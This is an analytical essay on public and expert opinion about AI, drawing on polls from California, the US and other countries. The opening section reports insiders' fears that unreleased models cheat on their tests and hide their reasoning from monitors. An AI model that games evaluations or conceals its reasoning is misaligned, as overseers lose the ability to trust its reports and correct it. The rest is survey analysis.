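By late 2026 some of the most serious alarm about AI came from the companies that make it. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that these models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely, which goes further than most Americans want.

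This is strong evidence that the doubts exist, but only weak evidence of how common they are. Mills did not conduct a survey, and "many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. Her sources were anonymous, and some worked outside the two companies. Worried employees also have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones. In September, however, Anthropic's head of alignment, who leads the work of making models behave as their makers intend, wrote publicly that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

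Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast, but their reasons may be quite different. The employees in Mills' report feared models that cheat on their tests and hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. The public worries about hacking and loss of control too, but also about jobs, privacy and children. An AI researcher can therefore be more afraid of AI than the average voter and still take little interest in the voter's fears.

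A person can fear a particular model without being pessimistic about AI. A chemist may believe a new drug will save thousands of lives and still refuse to sell it before the trials are finished. Some of the employees who want to hold back a model may be among those who expect the most from it, because they have seen what it can do. They could sincerely give the optimistic answer to most of Pew's questions.

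Several employees also told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and staff feared that their leaders would put profit first. These well-paid insiders were making nearly the same complaint that outsiders make about elites. The companies disputed the implication. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even when that was costly. Whether or not the employees were right about the executives, the views of AI companies' staff are a poor guide to those of their leaders.

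### Knowledge, self-interest and self-selection

Demographic differences explain some of the gap between experts and the public. Men are more hopeful about AI than women, and 74% of the experts were men. Half were Asian, and Asian Americans are more hopeful than other groups. If American adults had the experts' mix of men and women, about 20% would expect AI to be good for the country, up from 17%. With the experts' racial mix, about 24% would. Both figures are far below the experts' 56%. Even among female experts, 36% were positive, compared with 22% of men in the general public.

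Using chatbots was not enough to make the public as enthusiastic as experts. In 2024, 98% of experts had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public. Among those users, 61% of experts and only 33% of the public called chatbots extremely or very helpful, perhaps because chatbots were better at writing code than at the tasks most people had for them. AI professionals often prefer to explain the rest of the gap by differences in knowledge, since that would mean the public would view AI more favorably if it understood more.

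The reversals are also hard to reconcile with the idea that knowledge simply makes people optimistic. Knowing more about AI seems to have made experts more confident that it will work, which would help patients but hurt truck drivers. Expertise in machine learning also does not make someone an authority on wages or elections. When computer scientists make predictions about the economy, their views on what the software will be able to do deserve more weight than a layperson's, but perhaps not their views on who will get the money.

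Experts can misjudge the technology as well. In forecasts that the AI Index collected, the public gave a higher probability than experts did that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of unsolved questions in mathematics, by 2030. An AI model has since proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. That makes the public's expectations harder to dismiss as ignorance, although one result doesn't make the public better forecasters, and some respondents may not have known how hard the problems were.

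Self-interest fits the experts' answers about companies very well but does less to explain their hopes for the country. Company experts trusted companies more than academics did, by 21 points, while the two groups differed only slightly in their confidence in government. For the country, 63% of company experts and 55% of academics expected a positive impact. The sample had only about 210 company experts, so chance could account for much of that difference. Both figures are more than three times the public's.

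Academics also have a stake in AI. A professor's grants and a student's job offers depend on AI being important, so comparing them with company staff understates how much a stake in the field can affect people's views. People can be influenced by self-interest without being dishonest. Someone with rare, well-paid skills may be right to expect to gain from AI, and the mistake, if there is one, is assuming that other people are in the same position.

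The remaining explanation is that people who already liked the idea of AI chose to work on it. Few people spend five years on a doctorate in something they expect to be bad for the world. People who change their minds may leave, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic, and a survey of current staff would then exclude them. Self-selection could also produce the pattern that looks like self-interest, because researchers who distrust companies may stay in universities.

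A single survey can't separate these explanations. Researchers would have to question students before they chose a field, then follow them as some joined AI companies and others did not. If those who joined were already more hopeful, self-selection would explain much of the gap, and if their trust in companies rose only after they were hired, self-interest would look more important. For now, self-selection and self-interest together seem the most plausible explanation for the experts' trust in companies and confidence about their own futures, while knowledge probably explains more of their confidence in what AI can do.

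## The Bay Area compared with the rest of California

The gap between AI experts and the public would also be a gap between Silicon Valley and everywhere else only if ordinary residents of the San Francisco Bay Area thought like the experts. California is a good place to check this, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the Bay Area and several pollsters report how opinion varies within the state. Their surveys show that Bay Area workers use AI more than other Californians and expect to use it more in future. But most Bay Area residents also think technology companies have too much power.

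### Work, growth and risk

For the *Carnegie California AI Survey*, Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues (2025) questioned 1,601 adults from YouGov's opt-in panel in June and July 2025. They defined the Bay Area as nine counties, from Sonoma in the north to Santa Clara in the south.

| | Bay Area | All of California | Rest of California (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who use AI at work daily or occasionally | 55% | 44% | 41% |
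| Workers who expect to use AI more at work | 61% | 48% | 45% |
| Workers who are very interested in AI training | 34% | 25% | 23% |
| Adults who call AI very important to US economic growth | 35% | 27% | 25% |
| Adults comfortable with private companies using their personal data | 33% | 25% | 23% |
| Adults who think AI can help them as voters and citizens | 37% | 33% | 32% |
| Adults who support teaching AI literacy in schools | 56% | 46% | 43% |

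The statewide figures include the Bay Area, which makes the region look less distinctive than it is. The last column excludes the Bay Area by assuming that a fifth of the sample lived there. Klaus and colleagues published the 43% for AI literacy outside the Bay Area, and the same calculation would have given 43.5%, so the assumption seems about right.

Bay Area residents were also less likely than other Californians to think AI will lead to fewer jobs, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Bay Area Stands Alone on AI* (2025). Still, the most common expectation in every region, including the Bay Area, was that AI would make the local job market worse within three years, and no region had a majority that expected it to improve California's economy. More than half of Bay Area workers said that AI had changed their careers or was making them consider how it might affect their prospects,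 but this figure doesn't show whether they were excited or frightened.

Bay Area residents worried more than other Californians about biased decisions, harmful content, declining quality of work, and hallucinations, which are false answers that an AI model presents as true. Concern about privacy, fraud, deepfakes and misinformation was broadly similar across regions. Answers were also similar on whether safety should come before innovation, and 53% of Californians strongly agreed that it should.

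The Carnegie commentary attributes the extra worry to greater use of AI. This is plausible for worry about hallucinations, since a lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents will eventually get one that doesn't exist. But Carnegie interviewed people only once, so its data can't show whether the use came before the worry. Politics could also explain some of the concern about bias. Statewide, 89% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned about bias, and the Bay Area is more Democratic than most of California.

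### Is it the place or the people?

The explanation from party politics describes a composition effect, a difference between places that arises from who lives there and not from the place itself. AI use could differ for the same reason. Graduates use AI at work more than other people, and the Bay Area has an unusually large share of graduates, so it would have more AI users even if its residents behaved exactly like people with the same education in Fresno or San Diego.

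According to Carnegie's figures, 51% of employed graduates across California use AI at work, compared with 55% of all workers in the Bay Area. Education alone doesn't seem to account for the Bay Area's rate, because even if every worker there had a degree and used AI at the same rate as graduates statewide, the figure would be only 51%.

Of course, not every worker in the Bay Area has a degree. The county tables in DHM Research's *DHM California Pulse* (2026), an April survey of 500 adults, include education, and about 55% of Bay Area respondents were graduates, compared with 42% statewide. If 42% of California's workers are graduates and 51% of them use AI at work, then about 39% of non-graduates must do so to produce the statewide 44%. For a region where 55% of workers are graduates, the prediction is:

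0.55 × 51% + 0.45 × 39% ≈ 46%

On these assumptions, education explains only about 2 of the 11 points between the Bay Area and the state as a whole.

Other traits could explain many of the remaining 9 points. Among workers with incomes over $100,000, 55% used AI at work, the same share as in the Bay Area. People who are young, well paid and highly educated probably use AI more than people with only one of those traits, and many such people live in the Bay Area. Occupation may matter most. A software engineer in San Jose would presumably use AI just as much in the same job in San Diego. To isolate the effect of location, researchers would have to compare Bay Area workers with people elsewhere who match them on age, income, education and occupation.

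### How much a regional figure can prove

The 4-point difference between the observed 55% and the predicted 51% is also too small to be conclusive. Carnegie's margin of error, plus or minus 3.4 points, applies to the whole sample of 1,601 people, and the margin for any smaller group is wider. If a fifth of the sample lived in the Bay Area, that group had about 320 people. If about 63% of them had jobs, as adults in DHM's survey did, Carnegie's figures for Bay Area workers come from roughly 200 people.

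A sample of 200 is an eighth the size of the full sample, so its margin of error is about 2.8 times as wide (the square root of 8), or nearly 10 points either way. The true share of Bay Area workers who use AI could plausibly be from about 45% to 65%. That range includes the 51% predicted for an all-graduate workforce and, just barely, the 46% predicted for a realistic one. The data are therefore consistent with Bay Area workers using AI no more than similarly educated people elsewhere.

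The evidence for a gap between the Bay Area and the rest of California is stronger. The gap was about 14 points for current use and 16 for expected use, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Among all adults, the margin is 8 or 9 points because the sample is larger. The 13-point gap on AI literacy in schools clearly exceeds that margin, while the 5-point gap on whether AI can help people as voters is well below it.

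Even these margins of error are somewhat too small, because they assume a random sample and YouGov's panel is opt-in. Carnegie also compared the regions on dozens of questions, and with that many comparisons, a few gaps will exceed the margin of error by chance. A commentary about how the Bay Area differs will naturally focus on the largest gaps.

Some regional gaps are smaller than the gap between men and women. Men were 16 points more hopeful than women that AI can help them as voters and citizens (41% against 25%), while Bay Area respondents were 9 points more hopeful than those in the Central Valley, the farming region in the middle of the state. Men and women differed by 15 points on AI literacy in schools, slightly more than the Bay Area differed from the other regions.

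### Other surveys of California

The best check on Carnegie's results is an October 2025 survey of 2,306 adults by the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC), which used a panel that Ipsos had recruited at random. *Californians and Their Economic Well-Being* (Baldassare, Bonner et al., 2025) reported that 57% of Bay Area workers used AI at work, compared with 48% statewide and 40% in the Central Valley. PPIC counted people who used AI even rarely, so its percentages don't match Carnegie's exactly. But PPIC's random sample and Carnegie's opt-in sample showed the same regional pattern, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

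The Bay Area did not stand out, however, in workers' fear of losing work. Workers in Los Angeles were the most likely to worry that they could lose their jobs or some of their hours to AI (40%), and those in Orange and San Diego counties were the least likely (22%). Los Angeles also had one of the highest shares of workers who expected AI to reduce jobs in their industry, at 56%, compared with 49% statewide. A few months earlier, Carnegie had similarly found that 57% of workers in Los Angeles expected fewer job opportunities for themselves.

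Los Angeles therefore looks like at least as much of an exception as the Bay Area. AI was a central issue in the 2023 Hollywood strikes, so the city's entertainment workers had direct experience of the problem. The makeup of the population could explain some of the difference here too, because Carnegie found that renters and people with lower incomes were more pessimistic about their job opportunities.

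TechEquity, an advocacy group that favours stronger rules for AI, asked Californians more directly how they felt. *How Californians Feel About AI* (2025) reports that 55% were more concerned than excited about future advances in AI, while 33% were more excited. Excitement was more common than concern only among younger men, "tech-savvy" adults and residents of Orange County, and not among Bay Area residents. The most concerned groups included residents of Sacramento and of the Inland Empire (the two counties east of Los Angeles).

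TechEquity used "tech-savvy" for registered voters who followed the news closely, took part in politics, and often posted political or social opinions online, so the label has little to do with working in technology. Orange County's result is also uncertain. The county supplied about a tenth of DHM's sample, and a similar share of TechEquity's 1,400 respondents would be about 140 people, with a margin of error of at least 8 points. Still, the result is consistent with PPIC's finding that workers in Orange and San Diego counties worried least about their jobs. If one part of California is unusually relaxed about AI, these surveys suggest that it is the coast south of Los Angeles rather than the Bay Area.

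TechEquity's results also complicate Carnegie's idea that familiarity with AI increases worry. Californians who knew more about AI were less worried about its risks but more strongly in favour of regulating it. Using AI every day may have different effects from understanding it, or the two surveys may have measured different kinds of worry.

DHM's April 2026 survey is more recent, but it is too small to compare regions reliably. Only 87 of its 500 respondents lived in the nine Bay Area counties, and none lived in Marin. A group that size has a margin of error of more than 10 points. The Bay Area is one of the richest parts of the country, yet only about 32% of its respondents had incomes of $100,000 or more, compared with 36% of the whole sample. The group was clearly not typical of the region in income, and may not have been typical in its views on AI either. This is also a reason to treat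 the 55% graduate share as a rough guide.

Sektnan (2026), in *Californians are using AI at work but still doubt its payoff*, reported DHM's statewide results: a majority of workers used AI on the job, but most Californians were not persuaded that it would strengthen the state's economy or improve conditions for workers. Widespread use can coexist with doubt about the benefits, so the Bay Area's higher use is weak evidence that its residents approve of AI.

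### Distrust close to home

The strongest evidence of how Bay Area residents view the technology industry comes from the Silicon Valley Poll, which the local think tank Joint Venture Silicon Valley publishes every year with the Bay Area News Group. In the 2026 edition, more than three in four residents thought leading technology companies had too much power, and almost four in five said that only the wealthy could thrive in the region (Joint Venture Silicon Valley, 2026). *Joint Venture survey shows optimism has ‘fizzled’ in Silicon Valley* (Bensen, 2026) reports that the poll covered 1,801 residents, 53% of whom said that hard work alone was not enough to build a good life there.

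The poll also asked about AI. Russell Hancock, the think tank's chief executive, told the San Jose Mercury News that "tech is split" and that half were deeply fearful, apparently meaning people who work in technology. If so, many of the people outsiders think of as the industry share the public's fears. Most technology workers are not AI insiders, though. A web designer at an online shop may see AI mainly as a threat to her job, and Hancock has said that some companies linked their job cuts to AI.

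The poll's margin of error does not seriously weaken these findings. San José Spotlight reported that an earlier edition, with 1,762 respondents, had a margin of less than 2 points. That figure is too low because even a random sample of that size has a margin of 2.3 points at the usual 95% confidence level, and weighting makes it wider. But an error of 3 or 4 points would still leave a very large majority who think the companies are too powerful.

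It is harder to know how much of this distrust has to do with AI. In the 2024 poll, 75% of registered voters already thought the technology industry had too much power and 69% thought it had lost its moral compass, according to The Star's *US poll* (2024). In addition, 80% blamed the industry for driving up housing and living costs. The share who think the companies are too powerful has barely changed since then, even though AI has become far more prominent. Some people may resent these companies because of high rents without having any opinion about AI.

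General pessimism about the region doesn't explain the distrust either. The Almanac, a local newspaper, reported that 47% of residents in the 2025 poll said the Bay Area was on the right track, up from 29% two years earlier. By 2026, 60% said it was on the wrong track. The view that technology companies have too much power stayed about as common through both changes.

The Silicon Valley Poll surveys only Bay Area residents, so it can't show whether they distrust the industry more than other people do. Californians across the state share some of their economic complaints. In PPIC's *Californians and Their Economic Well-Being* (2025), 35% of likely voters in the Bay Area said it was still true that people who work hard get ahead, compared with 33% statewide. The cost of living is also a statewide worry. In DHM Research's *CA Pulse* (2026), 32% of Californians called it the state's most important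 problem and another 15% chose housing affordability.

Silicon Valley's richest residents live unusually close to everyone else. The richest tenth of residents hold 75% of the wealth and the poorer half hold less than 1%, according to Joint Venture figures reported in The Almanac. Average wages are $189,000, but 44% of renters struggle with their rent. About 410,000 jobs, roughly a quarter of the area's total, involve tasks that AI can now perform. Those jobs will not necessarily disappear, but many of the people who hold them have good reason to wonder whether they will.

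Hancock sees "populist fervor" in the region and a distrust of technology that he says would have been unthinkable a generation ago. Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist at Stanford, told The Almanac that Silicon Valley had resentment and class division, but he doubted that this fitted the usual definition of populism. When Bernie Sanders warned of AI's dangers at Stanford in February 2026, the crowd gave him rousing ovations. People who attend a Sanders speech are not typical residents, but the poll suggests that many of their neighbours would have agreed with at least part of his speech.

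### Places or professions?

The divide between AI insiders and their neighbours appears much larger than that between the Bay Area and the rest of California. Carnegie's widest regional gap in the table is about 16 points. In Pew's 2024 surveys, experts and the public were 50 points apart on whether AI would improve how people do their jobs. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but only a very large wording effect would reverse it.

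The two divides are connected because polls of the Bay Area include insiders. Suppose insiders make up 5% of the region's adults and are 50 points more likely than their neighbours to give a hopeful answer. They would raise the regional average by 2.5 points. To produce a 10-point regional gap by themselves, they would have to make up a fifth of all adults, far more people than the industry could plausibly employ. Other residents must therefore differ somewhat from people elsewhere in the state, perhaps because more of them have degrees, work in other parts of the technology industry, or have employers who adopted AI early.

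Regional averages could also hide a larger local difference. Only 39 of DHM's 87 Bay Area respondents lived in San Francisco or Santa Clara County, where much of the AI industry is based, and the rest lived in places as different as Oakland and Napa. A survey of a few San Francisco neighbourhoods might find far more enthusiasm. A better test would be to survey several thousand Bay Area residents, record their occupations, and ask the same questions of people in similar jobs elsewhere.

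Axios reported that executives were surprised by how negative public opinion is. Living in the Bay Area is a poor excuse for now, since people there distrust the industry by about three to one. If executives don't hear about this distrust, it is more likely because they spend most of their time with other insiders.

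## Other regions and other countries

Outside California, the clearest geographical difference in American opinion on AI is between cities and the countryside. In *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, reports that 25% of urban residents and 15% of rural ones thought AI would do more to help society than hurt it. According to Axios' *AI adoption splits along urban-rural lines* (2026), more than half of urban respondents thought AI was likely to act in the public interest, compared with less than 40% of rural ones.

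### City and country

A 10-point gap is fairly large for a question about AI. When Pew Research Center asked in February 2026 what impact AI would have on society over twenty years, Republicans were 5 points more likely than Democrats to expect a positive one (19% against 14%), and no two age groups differed by more than 4 points. If the surveys are comparable, the share of Americans who are hopeful about AI varies more by where they live than by age or party.

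In Pew's survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact, compared with 35% of those aged 65 and over. The older group was 13 points more likely to be unsure, but no more hopeful. Rural residents who don't expect AI to help society may likewise be unsure rather than hostile.

Education and income are more likely than party, age or race to explain the gap between city and country. Cities have more Democrats and more young adults than rural areas do, and both groups were slightly less hopeful than average in Pew's survey, so these differences alone would make urban adults less hopeful than rural ones. Race could explain a small part of the gap, because 30% of Asian adults expected a positive impact, twice the share of White adults, and most Asian Americans live in metropolitan areas. But even if they made up a tenth of urban adults and none of rural ones, they would raise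 the urban figure by only about 1.5 points.

Despite the gap in hope, Stanford HAI reports that in all 50 states, more people worried that federal regulation of AI would not go far enough than that it would go too far. The national figures were 41% and 27%. But rural residents worry more than other Americans about how data centres will affect electricity costs and farmland, as Cross reported for NPR Illinois.

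### Where Americans use AI

People in and around cities also use AI more. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* estimates that 32.9% of working-age people use it in metropolitan counties, which include suburbs, compared with 21.7% in counties with smaller towns and 16.2% in rural counties. The *AI Diffusion US Technical Report* (2026) explains that many counties have too little data for a direct estimate. Microsoft fills the gaps with a model and adjusts for broadband and computer access, so the county figures are less certain than their decimal points suggest.

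AI use in technical hubs such as Seattle, Boston and Austin is much better documented than opinion about AI. Axios' *Washington ranks among top states for AI use* (2025) reports that Washington State's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was 1.51 times what its population would predict. That figure covers the whole state, including places that have little in common with Seattle, and doesn't measure approval of AI.

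Living near AI researchers doesn't seem to make a city's residents heavy users. Pittsburgh, home to Carnegie Mellon University, one of the world's leading centres of AI research, had the lowest usage of the 35 largest metropolitan areas in Microsoft's data, at just over 25%. Washington, D.C., had the highest, at almost 40%. It also sends the most ChatGPT messages per person, which Sherwood News' *The way different states use ChatGPT could tell us a lot* connects to its many federal agencies.

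State rankings for AI use depend on the product and the measure. In Microsoft's estimates, Maryland came first at 36.3%, followed by Utah, Texas, Virginia and New Jersey, according to Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (2026). California was not in the top five, but it ranked third for Claude use, behind Washington, D.C., and Utah, according to Axios' *California is among the top states for AI use* (2025).

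Anthropic's index divides a place's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. California accounted for about 25% of American use and scored 2.13, which implies it has about 12% of the country's working-age people (25 divided by 2.13). Microsoft measures how many people use AI, while Anthropic's index measures how much they use Claude, so a programmer who works with Claude all day counts far more than someone who asks it for a recipe once a month. The index therefore favours places with many programmers. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations on Claude's consumer service in February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026).

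Claude use is becoming more even across states. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of the total from the five states with the heaviest use per person fell from 30% to 24%. Anthropic estimates that at that pace, use per person would be roughly equal across states in five to nine years. If heavier use leads to approval, differences in opinion between states should shrink too, which pollsters will be able to check.

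### Whether approval rises with use

AI use and approval are both higher in cities than in the countryside, but high use doesn't appear to come with high approval in college towns. The 15 counties with the highest AI use in Microsoft's data all have a college or university, and in Williamsburg, Virginia, nearly three-quarters of residents use AI. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Axios that college-age people are the heaviest users and among the loudest critics.

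Smith's remark is only an executive's impression, but national polling supports it. In Pew's February survey, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over, and the younger adults were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and on their own lives. Students may use AI because their classmates do, or because employers will expect it, without being glad it exists.

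Within many countries, excitement about AI is more common among those who have heard a lot about it. In South Korea, 39% of them were more excited than concerned, compared with 19% of those who had heard only a little, according to Pew Research Center (2025). But countries that use Claude more are not always more excited about AI. Canadians use Claude at 2.9 times the rate expected from their population, by Anthropic's figures, yet only 9% were more excited than concerned, the lowest share in any of the 25 countries Pew surveyed. Indians and Nigerians use Claude at only 0.27 and 0.2 times the expected rate, and they were much less likely than Canadians to be more concerned than excited.

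Anthropic found that national income accounts for much of the difference in AI use between countries. Income affects how many people can afford a computer and how many have office jobs, whatever they think of AI, so use can easily be high in a rich country where approval is low.

### Where the United States ranks

Americans are among the people most worried about AI. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports Pew's surveys of 25 countries from the first half of 2025. Pew asked the same question about AI's growing use in daily life that it asks in its US surveys.

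| Country | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% |
| Australia | 49% | 38% | 13% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% |
| Canada | 45% | 45% | 9% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% |
| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% |
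| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% |
| Median of 25 countries | 34% | 42% | 16% |

Outside the United States, Pew interviewed about 1,200 people per country on average, so the differences among the top few countries are too small to mean much. Americans mostly answered online, while people in nearly all the other countries spoke to an interviewer. Some people may give more cheerful answers to an interviewer than they would online. This difference is unlikely to explain the American result, because Italians answered by phone and Brazilians in person, and both were about as worried as Americans.

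Countries with low concern about AI weren't necessarily enthusiastic about it. No more than 29% of people in any country were mainly excited. Most South Koreans said they were equally concerned and excited. In India, about a quarter of people gave none of the three answers, and only 14% had heard a lot about AI.

Newer surveys also place the United States among the more pessimistic countries. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that, among the 32 countries in the 2026 Ipsos AI Monitor, Americans were the most likely to expect AI to make their country's economy worse. Canada, Australia and Britain showed a similar pattern of high nervousness and low excitement. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that AI products made 62% of Britons nervous, compared with an average of 50% across the 32 countries, and excited only 29%. These figures are averages for all of Britain,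 and London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, may differ from the rest of the country as much or as little as the Bay Area differs from the rest of California.

Edelman, a public-relations firm, surveyed about 1,000 people in each of five countries in October 2025. The following figures come from its *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025). The last two columns give the share of the poorest and richest quarters of respondents in each country who thought generative AI would leave "people like me" behind.

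| Country | Reject growing use of AI | Embrace it | Trust AI | Left behind: poorest quarter | Left behind: richest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 49% | 17% | 32% | 65% | 47% |
| United Kingdom | 46% | 18% | 36% | 71% | 38% |
| Germany | 42% | 16% | 39% | 59% | 40% |
| Brazil | 24% | 35% | 67% | 33% | 22% |
| China | 10% | 54% | 87% | 36% | 21% |

Trust in AI had risen by 10 points in Britain since November 2023, and by 2 points in the United States.

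Brazilians were far more worried about AI than Germans in Pew's survey, but far more welcoming of it in Edelman's. This may be partly because the pollsters reached different people. Edelman questioned people online, as Ipsos does for its Monitor, and in poorer countries online samples contain too many educated city dwellers. Pew interviewed Brazilians face to face, and it found that people with less education were generally more concerned about AI and had heard less about it.

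This bias probably exaggerates enthusiasm in poorer countries, but it would have to be very large to erase the gap with the United States. If Edelman's survey missed a quarter of Brazilians, and only 15% of those missed would embrace AI, the national figure would fall from 35% to 30%, still well above the American 17%. Germans looked relatively calm in Pew's survey and resistant in Edelman's, but the questions differed. A German who is equally concerned and excited about AI may still not want more of it.

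### Why some countries worry more

Ipsos attributes American negativity to widespread distrust and a belief that the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful". Some of Pew's international figures fit this explanation. In India and Israel, 89% and 72% of people trusted their own country to regulate AI, and concern about AI was low. Only 22% of Greeks trusted their country to do so, and 47% of Greeks were mainly concerned. Americans, however, were twice as trusting as Greeks, at 44%, but at least as worried. Indonesians were among the most trusting, at 74%, but their concern was about average.

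The American figure varies between surveys as well. Stanford HAI cites a survey in which 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with an average of 54%. Answers about trust may partly reflect views of AI itself, since Pew found that people enthusiastic about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it.

Differences between American political parties give mixed support to the theory that people worry less about AI when they trust their government to regulate it. In 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI, but the two parties were almost equally concerned about it. The changes over time fit the theory better. From 2024 to 2026, the share with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70%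 to 61% among Republicans, and over roughly the same period Democrats overtook Republicans in concern. Democrats may have become warier of AI because they lost confidence in the government's ability to control it, or Donald Trump's return to office may have made them more negative about both.

Several of the countries with the highest general trust in institutions are also relatively relaxed about AI. Edelman (2026) scores trust at 80 in China and 74 in India. The Chinese figure needs particular caution, because people in an authoritarian state have reason to be careful about what they tell pollsters. Edelman did not ask Chinese respondents whether they trusted government leaders to tell the truth about AI.

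Another theory, that people welcome new technology when their living standards have been rising, fits only some countries. It fits South Korea, which became rich within two generations, and Italy, where growth has been weak for decades. But growth in Japan has been weak for decades too, and only 28% of Japanese were mainly concerned about AI. Expectations for the future don't explain the differences between countries any better. Communicate magazine's *Public trust declines as economic anxiety deepens, survey finds* reports that few people in France, Germany, Canada and the United States think the next generation will be better off, yet Germans were much less concerned about AI than Americans were.

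People in Italy, Brazil and Greece are just as worried about AI as people in English-speaking countries. The similarity among English-speaking countries might support the argument that their elites have looked after themselves since about 1980 and so lost the public's confidence, but any account of the backlash based on those elites' conduct needs a separate explanation for the other three countries.

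Expected personal gain is the explanation that best fits attitudes to AI in Edelman's five countries. In the three countries where more people reject AI than embrace it, about half or more of respondents expected people like them to be left behind, averaging the income groups by size. In Brazil and China, fewer than a third did. Even the richest quarter of Americans were more likely to expect this than the poorest quarter of Chinese or Brazilians. However, five countries are a very small sample, and people may expect to be left behind because they already dislike AI.

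Fear of losing one's own job is a less convincing explanation. In the Ipsos survey, American workers were less likely than workers worldwide to expect AI to replace them, and less likely to say it had saved them time at work (49%, against an average of 62%). Many Americans may therefore expect to keep their jobs but gain little from AI. Expectations of personal benefit also differ within countries, with a gap between the poorest and richest quarters of 18 points in the United States and 33 points in Britain.

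## Income, education and occupation

Poor Americans are more likely than rich ones to expect AI to leave them behind, but that doesn't make the backlash a working-class revolt. "Class" can mean income, education or occupation, and survey results about AI differ depending on which is used. A plumber, for example, may earn more than a librarian with a master's degree. When pollsters ask people whether AI threatens their own work, their answers differ much more clearly by income than by education.

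### Three measures, different answers

Gallup asked workers in 2023 whether they worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete, and America's New Majority Project's *Replaced by a Machine?* lists the answers by group. In October 2025, Baldassare and colleagues asked employed Californians how concerned they were about possibly losing their job or some of their hours because of AI. In June, Ipsos (2026) asked a random sample of 4,531 adults about the possibility that AI would put "me or someone in my household" out of work. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) describes how the answers varied by education. Also in June, Noble Predictive Insights asked 2,585 registered voters about AI replacing people's jobs, and The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) reports on that survey.

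| Who answered | What the figures show | By education | By income |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workers, 2023 | Worried | 20% of graduates, 24% of others | 17% at $100,000 or more, 27% below that |
| California workers, October 2025 | Very or somewhat concerned | Generally similar | About 30% at $100,000 or more, about 67% under $20,000 |
| US adults, June 2026 | Concerned (53% overall) | Fairly even | Not reported |
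| US registered voters, June 2026 | Very concerned (36% overall) | 40% with a high-school education or less | 41% under $50,000 |

The 2023 figures allow the cleanest comparison because the same workers answered the same question. The gap between income groups was 10 points, while the gap between education groups was only 4. The California survey shows a similar pattern with a much larger income gap, partly because it separates out the poorest workers. Few workers have incomes under $20,000, so that group was probably small. If it had 100 people, the margin of error would be about 9 points, far too little to explain a gap of more than 35.

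Age may explain some of the income gap. Young people usually earn less, and in the 2023 poll, 28% of workers under 35 were worried, compared with 13% of those aged 55 and over. Race also overlaps with income. In California, 48% of Black workers were concerned about losing work to AI, compared with 26% of white workers. None of these surveys reports how worry varies with income among people of the same age and race.

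The voter poll is weaker evidence of concern about people's own jobs than it looks. It found that 72% of people aged 65 and over were concerned, although many of them must be retired. The Center Square describes their concern as covering the jobs of "others in the community". Some people in poorer households may also have been thinking of their neighbours or children.

Surveys by occupation find anxiety among both well-paid and lower-paid workers. *Most US Workers Fear Obsolescence In AI Era* (Prenori, 2026) reports that the testing organisation ETS found 58% of American workers feared becoming obsolete in the future workforce. The figure was 74% among technology workers and 73% in financial services, two industries that pay well. *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (Axios, 2026) reports a January poll in which 49% of lower-wage workers thought they could lose their jobs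 to AI and 56% thought they might have to change jobs.

These percentages depend heavily on how definite a threat the question describes. In most Gallup surveys between 2023 and early 2026, only 3% to 4% of workers said their job was very likely to disappear within five years because of new technology. A bank analyst could easily fear becoming obsolete one day and still expect to have the same job in 2031. Readers would learn very little about either group by comparing finance workers' answers to one of these questions with cleaners' answers to the other.

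### What graduates think

In the June Reuters/Ipsos poll, half of graduates said they used AI regularly, compared with 34% of people without degrees. Reuters' own report says that worry about jobs was spread fairly evenly across education levels. Some accounts of the poll say, without support from that report, that graduates were also the most worried about their jobs, a combination that da Costa, in *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*, presents as a central contradiction in Americans' relationship with AI.

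The mistake may come from the gap between the parties. Democrats were 14 points more likely than Republicans to worry about jobs in their household, and Reuters mentions that the Democratic Party attracts more graduates. But that would produce only a small gap by education. If graduates were 10 points more likely than other people to be Democrats and 10 points less likely to be Republicans, the difference between the parties would make them only 1.4 points more likely to worry (10% of 14).

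Graduates used to worry much less than other workers that their jobs would become obsolete. Gallup found that the share of graduates with this fear rose from 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2023, while the share among workers without degrees stayed at about 24%. ChatGPT, which could do office tasks such as writing memos, was released between the two polls. Until then, people had mostly associated automation with factory robots and self-service tills.

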